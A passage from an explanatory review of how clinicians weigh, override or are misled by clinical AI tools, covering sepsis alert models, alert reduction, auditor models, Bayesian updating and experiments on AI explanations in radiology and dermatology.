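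Removing unimportant warnings does not end overriding either. In the practices studied in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, interaction alerts had already been screened to remove minor ones, and clinicians still overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts. As the previous section described, reviewers judged about a third of a sample of these overrides inappropriate. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most, so it may not represent their colleagues. Still, a habit of dismissing alerts does more harm when more of them are worth heeding.

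### The Epic Sepsis Model and TREWS

Sepsis prediction has the same problem with rarity. It also has more chances to raise a false alarm, because a sepsis model may recalculate a patient's risk every 15 minutes throughout a hospital stay, whereas a drug warning appears when a doctor places an order.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* describes a later test by University of Michigan researchers on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, which gives a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. A clinician who re-examined the patient at every alert would have had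 to make 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis developing within the next four hours.

Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. Of the 843 sepsis cases that the model flagged, only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, so about one alert in 38 was useful, counting false alarms. This is likely because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a doctor could set off an alert by starting to treat the illness it warned about. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, concludes that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology". Overriding such an alert does not harm the patient, but a study that compared alerts with diagnoses would count it as rejecting correct advice.

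Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the other system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). After feedback from clinicians, they made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* summarises two years of use at five hospitals. TREWS produced 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient encounters, or about one for every 15 encounters. Clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89% of the alerts, including 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

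TREWS stands out because clinicians examined nearly every alert before deciding whether to accept it, even though most turned out to be false. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated and rejected the other 62%, but this high override rate alone doesn't show that the system failed. Simpler rules at other hospitals had been right for fewer than 20% of the patients they flagged, so a clinician who opened a TREWS alert was more likely to find a real case.

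A separate study of more than 764,000 encounters found that patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news brief from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response, although Mirugwe calls it a trial. Staff may have responded sooner on quieter wards, or to patients whose sepsis was obvious and easier to treat, so the association is encouraging but does not show how many deaths the alerts prevented. Mirugwe credits the system's success largely to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it, but acknowledges that the two systems also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them.

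Both systems have changed since. Bayesian Health now sells TREWS, and the FDA cleared the company's device for flagging sepsis in April 2026. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare would pay extra for the device's use. The device monitors every adult in the emergency department or on a ward, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The FDA compared it with an older product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, which scores only patients for whom a clinician has already ordered a blood culture. Sepsis is much rarer among all patients than among those with a blood culture, so the new device needs a higher specificity to reach the same PPV.

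Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. Version 2 trains on each hospital's own data, whereas version 1 used the same fixed weights everywhere (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 health care organisations still ran version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84 for version 1 and between 0.82 and 0.92 for version 2. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. To compare false alarms fairly, they set each version's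 threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The PPV, the share of alerts that were correct, was then 7–14% for version 1 and 13–26% for version 2. Version 2 was clearly better, but a clinician who judged its alerts perfectly would still override at least 74% of them, and the model would miss 40% of sepsis cases.

The results also show that PPV can be higher where a condition is rarer, if specificity is high enough. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the analysed patients had sepsis, compared with 4.1% at the University of Michigan, but the PPV was 20% at MetroHealth and 13% at Michigan. Specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan, so for every 1,000 patients the model would wrongly flag about 39 at MetroHealth and 163 at Michigan.

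Those PPVs count each patient once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) points out that many studies evaluate sepsis models only this way, although clinicians see predictions one at a time. Wong and colleagues counted every prediction above the threshold and found that staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Their study measured the model's accuracy, not clinicians' responses, so it is still unclear whether clinicians override version 2 less often.

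### Reducing the number of alerts

The simplest way to cut alerts is to raise the score that triggers one. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose a higher threshold lowers sensitivity from 80% to 60% and raises specificity from 90% to 96%. The system then gives 12 true alerts and 39 false ones, so the PPV rises from 14% to 24%. Staff receive 59 fewer false alerts, but the system misses eight patients instead of four. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely clinicians are to catch the four additional patients without an alert.

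Epic defended version 1 of its sepsis model in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, saying that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. It would also miss more cases of sepsis, and the model already missed 67% of them at the threshold the Michigan researchers tested. Changing the threshold lowers one type of error but raises the other, while a better model can lower both. Hospitals also can't copy each other's thresholds. To catch 60% of cases with version 2, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

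Hospitals can also sort alerts by severity, interrupting the doctor only for the most dangerous problems, showing lesser ones as a line of text, and switching off alerts that almost never matter. This approach, called tiering, is popular, but the evidence for it is limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, describes it as feasible in studies at single sites.

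Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. The pharmacists may have paid more attention to the remaining alerts, but the rate would also fall if the hospital had only removed alerts they were overriding anyway. For example, if pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they now override 43 of 50, or 86%, and accept the same seven as before. Even then, the hospital would have saved its staff 50 interruptions.

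A third option is to stop repeating an alert that the clinician has already dismissed. In the New York data, after clinicians overrode a drug warning once, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats for the same patient, so hiding the repeats would probably have changed almost no prescriptions. After overriding a reminder about recommended care, they accepted about 12% of the repeats, and some of those patients might otherwise have missed a vaccine or a screening test. A hospital might therefore silence repeated drug warnings sooner than repeated reminders, provided the first override was sound.

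For sepsis, Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silences alerts for eight hours after each one. The rule substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of those left were still false. It also carries a risk that doesn't arise with vaccines. If a nurse rightly dismisses an alert at noon and the patient deteriorates at three, the system won't send another until eight.

### Models that filter other models

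A more recent idea is to use a second model, called an auditor, to hide unreliable predictions from clinicians. The auditor learns from the first model's past errors to estimate whether each new prediction is likely to be wrong or unusually uncertain.

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated clinicians' responses to AI predictions using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The AI predicted which arriving patients would die or need intensive care, and which would return within 30 days of going home. The clinicians' own decisions came from the records, but the researchers wrote the rules for how they responded to the AI. Simulated clinicians always accepted the AI's prediction if the patient was elderly, took many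 medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. For other patients, they accepted it 20% of the time. In both cases, they changed their decision only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had expected.

The table gives the AUROC for each arrangement. Brown and colleagues tried three auditors, and the last column shows whichever did best.

| Task and hospital | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with every prediction | Clinician with auditor |
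|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Arrival, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Arrival, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |

Clinicians made better discharge decisions than the AI, and seeing all its predictions made their decisions much worse. The auditor prevented most of this damage, but the result beat clinicians working alone only in Nashville. For arriving patients, the AI was better than clinicians, and the auditor hid predictions that would have helped. This did the most harm when Brown and colleagues substituted a simulated AI that was right 95% of the time. In Nashville, clinicians who saw all of its predictions scored 0.941, but those with one of the auditors scored 0.772, the same as with no AI.

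The assumed acceptance rates probably make suppression look more useful than it would be in practice. A simulated clinician always accepts a mistaken warning about an elderly patient, so hiding the warning is the only way to keep the clinician from following it. Real clinicians reject many such warnings. Brown and colleagues varied the 20% rate and got similar results, but they did not test removing or changing individual rules, including the 100% rule.

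An auditor trained on clinicians' overrides instead of the AI's errors would hide sound advice that was hard to follow, which is the suppression bias that Singh and colleagues describe. Even a well-trained auditor leaves clinicians unsure whether the absence of an alert means that the patient is at low risk or that the auditor hid a warning. Brown and colleagues also worry that clinicians who learn that the system hides doubtful predictions may trust the remaining alerts too readily and follow wrong ones that the auditor missed.

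## Clinicians' own judgement, confidence and expertise

Clinicians have to weigh each AI recommendation against their own judgement of the patient. They have usually examined the patient or read the scan themselves, and they may have information the software lacks. Probability theory gives a standard for how much a recommendation should change their judgement, and several recent experiments compare clinicians with that standard.

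### How far a recommendation should change a clinician's mind

The calculation is simplest in odds. If a clinician puts the chance of a disease at 10%, she expects one such patient in ten to have it, so the odds are 1 to 9. An AI flag multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which compares how often the software flags patients with the disease and patients without it:

> Odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

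> Likelihood ratio of a flag = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

For software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 9, the sensitivity divided by the 10% false positive rate. A clinician who estimated a 10% chance of disease before seeing the flag should raise her estimate to 50%, because the odds go from 1 to 9 to 9 to 9. If she had good reason to start at 1%, her estimate should rise only to about 8%. Two clinicians can therefore respond differently to the same flag and both be right. The positive predictive value (PPV) comes from the same calculation, with the prevalence among all screened patients as the starting estimate.

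This calculation assumes that the flag is new evidence. Suppose the clinician based her 10% on a faint shadow on an X-ray, and the same shadow set off the flag. Among patients whose X-rays look like this one, the software might flag 90% of those with the disease but also 30% of those without it, which is a likelihood ratio of only 3. The odds of disease are then 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. Multiplying by 9 would give too high a probability because it counts the shadow twice.

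Whether to treat also depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and C the cost of treating a patient who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

> p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is twice C, the threshold is one third. The clinician should then accept the flag if her estimate is 50% and override it if her estimate is 25%, so counting the shadow twice would lead her to treat when she should not. If B is four times C, the threshold is 20%, and she should accept the flag at either estimate.

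An override can be sound and still turn out badly. If a clinician rightly overrides AI recommendations to treat patients who each have a 25% chance of disease, about one in four of those patients will have it. A reviewer who looked only at outcomes would call the overrides for those patients inappropriate.

### Radiologists who undervalue the AI and count evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how closely radiologists come to this standard. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. They sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. Some read the same X-rays with and without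 the AI, so the researchers could see how each estimate changed. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI, an academic model from 2019 called CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.85, and ideally combining its predictions with the radiologists' would have raised that to 0.88. Yet radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw the predictions. Their probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, so they had not ignored it. The clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' answer.

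Average performance was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave the finding a very low probability or when they were unsure themselves. They did worse when it gave a mid-range probability or when they were already confident that the finding was absent.

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

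> log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's prediction and their own reading, using a likelihood ratio that already allowed for any overlap between them. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.88. In the version of the behavioural model that fitted best, they also made no allowance for overlap, although they and the AI had looked at the same image. With these weights, a radiologist who starts with an estimate of 10% and sees an AI prediction with a likelihood ratio of 9 would end at about 20%.

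If the overlap has cut the true ratio to 3, the right answer is 25%, so the two errors nearly cancel in this example, but they don't always. Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make a decision worse, because the radiologist still moves part of the way towards the right answer, whereas counting evidence twice can move her away from it. Suppose that 10% of X-rays show a certain finding and the AI puts this one at 30%. That is evidence for the finding if taken alone, but a radiologist who has already noticed a shadow and thinks the finding likely should perhaps lower her estimate, since the AI analysed the same shadow and gave only 30%. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

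Carelessness and hostility to AI are unlikely explanations, because bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference and only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate. The radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI's probability was close to zero, so they were not simply afraid to rule a finding out.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, a hospital would do best to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. That conclusion depends on the AI and the task. In the ear study, where the AI was far more accurate than the average reader, readers who saw its diagnoses improved greatly.

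### Danish doctors, an AI tool and a dipstick

Chest X-rays are an extreme case of overlap between the information the AI uses and the information the doctor has. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, studied a tool that would mostly use information the doctor does not have in front of her. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each of six patients, the doctor estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. She then saw a test result and answered both questions again.

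Huang and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to receive a result from either a urine dipstick, a familiar test that detects signs of white blood cells, or a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's records. They gave both tests a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. A positive result therefore had a likelihood ratio of 2, and a negative result had a ratio of one third, calculated as (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity.

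Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18 percentage points after a dipstick result but only 11 after an AI result, a 41% smaller change. Much of the gap came from doctors who ignored the AI altogether. In most of their cases, 34% of doctors in the AI group changed their estimates by less than three points, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

The other doctors responded to a positive AI result as strongly as to a positive dipstick, but they still gave too little weight to a negative AI result. The table shows the probability that a doctor who starts at 50% would reach using each group's average weights. These averages include doctors who disregarded the result.

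| Result | Correct estimate | Estimate after dipstick | Estimate after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

A negative result deserves more weight than a positive one because the test misses few infections but gives many false positives. Doctors allowed for this with the dipstick, but they gave positive and negative AI results equal weight. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since doctors learn early that the dipstick is good for ruling out infection but have no such rule of thumb for a new AI tool. Knowing the tool's sensitivity and specificity was evidently not enough to prevent the error. The error also affected treatment, as doctors were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

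One possible defence of the doctors is that part of the AI tool's prediction may have reflected information they already had, because the tool used the patient's medical history and the written case listed some of it. A careful doctor would then discount the prediction a little, but would have no reason to ignore it.

The second part of the experiment makes this defence doubtful. Doctors saw three more patients, each with an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. Huang and colleagues told some doctors that the AI had already used the dipstick result, which made the dipstick redundant, and told the others that it had not. Both groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount. In otherwise matching cases, prescriptions nearly doubled when a redundant positive dipstick appeared beside a positive AI result. Doctors who ignored an overlap they had been told about were probably not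 discounting the AI because of a subtler one.

Both experiments therefore found that doctors gave an AI too little weight and also treated repeated evidence as new, so it would be misleading to say that these doctors simply trust AI too much or too little. The same doctor may dismiss a useful negative prediction in one case and, in the next, prescribe an antibiotic because two results that reflect the same evidence seem to confirm each other.

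### When the AI is wrong

The AI in the Danish experiment was as accurate as stated. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) examined what physicians do when the AI's classification is worthless and they see growing evidence against it. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

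The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
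|---|---|---|
| **Drug works equally for all** | | |
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Average rating (correct: 50) | 70 | 51 |
| **Drug does not work** | | |
| Share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating (correct: 0) | 68 | 47 |

When the drug worked, physicians withheld it from 44% of the patients with the less favourable label, who would have benefited just as much. They also gave it to most of the patients with the favourable label when it did not work, and came to believe it was effective.

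Acting on the labels made them harder to disprove. In the first experiment, a typical physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. She would have seen about 19 recoveries in that group and 14 in the other. This difference arose because she had treated more of the first group, but it made the labels seem right.

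Some persistence was reasonable, since 60 patients are too few to rule out a modest difference between two groups. This justification is weaker for the useless drug, because physicians in the second experiment left about 25 of their 60 patients untreated, and those patients recovered just as often as the treated ones.

In a British study, *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals whether patients on intravenous antibiotics could switch to tablets. Each clinician judged 12 written cases, some with the usual information alone and some with an AI recommendation as well. They report that clinicians were able to identify and ignore incorrect advice, and that many decisions were much the same with and without the AI.

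Clinicians did follow the AI in one direction, becoming less likely to switch. Where Bolton and colleagues found a significant difference, the AI had reduced the odds of switching to about an eighth (odds ratio 0.13). According to *AI Support Shifts Antibiotic Switching Decisions*, a trade-press account of the study, the clearest change came in a case where both the AI and a second, guideline-based tool advised against switching. Most clinicians without these tools chose to switch, while most with them did not. Half of the participants still said the AI had not changed their decisions.

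The study's evidence is too weak to challenge concerns about automation bias, although *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), a summary by CAMO-Net, the research network behind the study, presents the result that way. Each clinician saw each case only once, so testing whether the AI misled anyone means comparing two groups with only 42 people in total. A comparison this small could easily have missed an effect even if wrong advice had changed the minds of one clinician in five. The study also counted advice as "incorrect" if it differed from the study's reference answer, but specialists in this field often disagree about the right answer.

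Even so, the two studies probably differ in more than sample size. The British clinicians knew the decision well from their own work and had the patient's data and a national checklist for switching, so they could form a firm opinion and see when the advice did not fit. The physicians treating the made-up disease knew nothing about a patient except the AI's label. They therefore had no starting estimate for the odds calculation that distinguished one patient from another, and it made sense for the label to guide their first decisions. Vinas and colleagues also did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and they suspect that participants assumed someone had.

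The studies also tested different skills. A clinician can reject a wrong recommendation about antibiotics by looking at the patient's chart. To discover that the labels were meaningless, physicians had to keep count over dozens of patients and compare those they treated with those they did not, because one patient recovering despite being labelled less sensitive is no surprise. Feedback after every patient helped little because the physicians' own choices determined what they saw. The comparison is even harder in ordinary practice, where outcomes may arrive weeks later or never.

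Familiarity does not always protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which researchers made some of an AI's outputs wrong but plausible. When radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed the wrong advice in 36% of the altered cases. When they read the scan first, they abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 34%. The second figure is more troubling because they had reached the right answer unaided. Clinicians seem best able to reject wrong advice when it conflicts with something they can see, which a plausible error may not do.

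### Seniority, confidence and attitudes to AI

If independent knowledge protects against bad advice, experts should resist it better than novices. They may also resist good advice. Jackson and colleagues found that 34 of the 45 studies in their review examined expertise, with mixed results:

| Question | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Who improved more with AI? | No clear difference in 9 studies; non-experts in 6; experts in 2 |
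| Did experts follow the AI less often? | Yes in 5 studies; no clear relationship in 5 |
| Did experts trust it less or find it less helpful? | Yes in 4 studies; no relationship in 1 |

Two studies also found experts less likely to follow incorrect advice. A later experiment with ten readers and 100 chest imaging cases suggests the same. The researchers think expertise may protect against a language model's persuasive but wrong reasoning, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

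Jackson and colleagues sensibly explain the mixed findings by arguing that expertise mainly affects how readily clinicians accept advice, and that whether their reluctance helps depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI. Experts who outperform the software lose little by ignoring it, but other experts will reject many correct answers if they do so. Studies also define experts differently, some by years of practice and others by rank or specialty. Even within one hospital, acceptance may not rise or fall steadily with seniority. In the ear study, senior residents gave way to the AI more often than professors or junior residents did.

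Among the 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from the AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed data from the same radiologists and considered both accuracy and calibration, meaning how closely a person's confidence matches their results. A radiologist who is 90% confident on average but right 75% of the time is miscalibrated by 15 percentage points. When the analysis included both traits, radiologists with lower accuracy gained more from the AI, as did those with better calibration.

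Radiologists who read scans less accurately have more to gain from AI, and those who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to defer to it. The finding is an association, so it does not prove that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would make them better at using AI.

Two studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians with less confidence in their first answer were more likely to switch to the AI's. Switching is the right response if clinicians are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong. Otherwise, overconfident clinicians will reject advice that would correct their mistakes, and hesitant ones will give up correct answers.

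Jackson and colleagues conclude that general attitudes to AI predicted acceptance in ten of eleven studies, which suggests a stronger influence. But those studies measured quite different things, including trust in AI, confidence in one's own ability and a preference for advice from humans. None of them tested whether clinicians with favourable attitudes made better decisions. These clinicians may simply accept more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

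More recently, Vinas and colleagues expected physicians enthusiastic about AI to follow the false labels more closely, but in the experiment where they measured attitudes, neither physicians' general views of AI nor their opinions of this system's reliability had a significant effect. In Denmark, doctors who disregarded the AI tool were more likely to write that they distrusted it or could not see how it worked, while those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it. Opinions about a particular tool may matter more than opinions about AI in general, since familiarity with generative AI did not predict which Danish doctors would use this one. Age, sex and the quality of their antibiotic prescribing did not predict use either, but doctors who used the tool tended to work in clinics that held more video and email consultations.

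Past experience with AI has a similarly limited effect. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, surveyed 420 US primary care physicians about a fictitious decision tool. Physicians who had used AI before, or who said they understood it well, more often felt that the tool had improved their care and their confidence in the decision, but they did not trust it more than other physicians did. The survey recorded physicians' impressions of an imaginary consultation, so it does not show that experienced users make better decisions.

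Kim and colleagues also varied the decision physicians faced. Those deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant said they relied on their own examination slightly more (about 0.15 points on a five-point scale) than those deciding whether to refer a patient for an ADHD assessment. The researchers attribute this to the greater risk of prescribing, although the two scenarios also involved different disorders. Greater risk is a good reason to require a higher probability before acting, because it raises C in the treatment threshold, but it doesn't justify giving the AI's evidence less weight when estimating that probability.

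## Explanations, confidence scores and the form of advice

Clinicians may use an AI's prediction better if they can see what it is based on. A radiologist who can see which part of a scan set off a bleed alert may notice that the AI flagged a calcium deposit. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration wants clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation. But a plausible explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

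Researchers can distinguish these effects the same way as with the two reliance ratios, by checking whether clinicians follow correct advice more often than incorrect advice. The difference between the two rates measures how well clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Suppose an explanation raises the share of right advice that clinicians follow from 60% to 80%, and the share of wrong advice from 20% to 40%. The gap between the two rates is still 40 points, so clinicians trust the AI more but are no better at recognising its mistakes. Their decisions may still improve, depending on how often the AI is right. If it is right in 80 of 100 cases, they follow 16 more correct recommendations and 4 more incorrect ones. If it is right in only 30, they follow 6 more correct ones and 14 more incorrect ones.

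### What each form lets a clinician check

| Form of advice | How it could expose an error | How it could merely persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | The clinician compares it with her own reading, with nothing else to distract her. | She cannot see the basis, so she may defer to the software's reputation. |
| Probability or confidence score | A low score warns her to look again. | A high score makes a wrong answer look certain. |
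| Highlighted image region | The mark sits on calcium, or outside the organ in question. | A mark in a sensible place seems to confirm the diagnosis, although it shows only where the software found its evidence. |
| List of influential factors | One factor is out of date or irrelevant to this patient. | Familiar risk factors look reasonable whether or not the prediction is right. |
| Written rationale | One step contradicts the patient's chart. | Fluent prose supplies a reason for any answer. |
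| Similar past cases | The cases plainly differ from this patient. | The software may select only cases that match its own diagnosis. |
| What other clinicians did | She sees that her plan is unusual and reconsiders it. | Common practice may be wrong for this patient. |

A confidence score helps only if wrong answers tend to receive lower scores. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 scans. If it reports 80% confidence every time, the score is accurate on average but doesn't show which 20 answers are wrong. Suppose instead that it reports 96% on half of the scans and 64% on the other half, and both figures are accurate. Eighteen of the 20 errors would be in the low-scoring half, so the radiologist would know which scans to check most carefully.

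### Heatmaps and deliberately biased models

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in *JAMA* that tested whether image explanations would expose a faulty model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half saw only the AI's ratings, while the other half also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the AI.

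The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist reports how their accuracy changed, in percentage points:

| | AI rating alone | AI rating with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
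| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Healthcare Dive reported that the heatmap recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the problem, because the heatmaps highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness.

The heatmaps contained the clue, but clinicians could use it only if they knew that a mark over bone was a reason to distrust a pneumonia rating. These clinicians were not radiologists and were answering an online survey, so the trial does not show whether specialists who read X-rays every day would have caught the error.

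### Skin diagnoses by physicians and lay people

A larger comparison of explanation types appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments. In one, 623 lay people decided whether each of 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images.

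Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one form of advice. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence level. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V. Each lay participant saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong on two of them. It was wrong on about one in five of the images that physicians saw.

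Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table gives the change for each form, in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

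The forms of advice that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. They did better overall because the AI was right on ten of the twelve images. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone for any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

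The result is partly due to how the researchers produced these explanations. A separate image model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it, even when it was wrong. GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case it presented the uneven shape of an unusual but harmless mole as a sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

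Physicians responded differently. Only 11.5% of their first-choice diagnoses were correct without AI, and AI assistance raised this by about 21 points. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) notes that the prediction alone added 25.8 points and the written explanation 17.7, but that the difference was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy barely changed with any form of advice. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead author's interpretation that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against her training, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

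That interpretation is plausible, but the physicians' results are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only when the physician would otherwise have been right, and these physicians were right about one time in nine. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have followed bad advice without changing her score.

Xu and colleagues also gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians, which makes the comparison fairer. The students deferred to the AI more often. However, the study classed people as deferential if they were never right on the images the AI got wrong. That includes anyone who would have missed those few images without help, so less skilled participants look more deferential than they are.

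Written explanations more clearly improved how well physicians' confidence matched their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask a dermatologist, which may matter more to the patient than a small change in her first guess. For lay people, however, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

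### Three forms of advice for treating sepsis

Another approach for treatment decisions is to make the advice less directive so that clinicians have to think for themselves. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with US critical care physicians and analysed 228 complete responses.

The AI system finds past patients who resemble the current one and estimates the risk of death under each combination of fluids and vasopressors. In records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had actually given. That advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. The researchers used six complex cases in the experiment, and the AI's advice in these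 cases was often poor.

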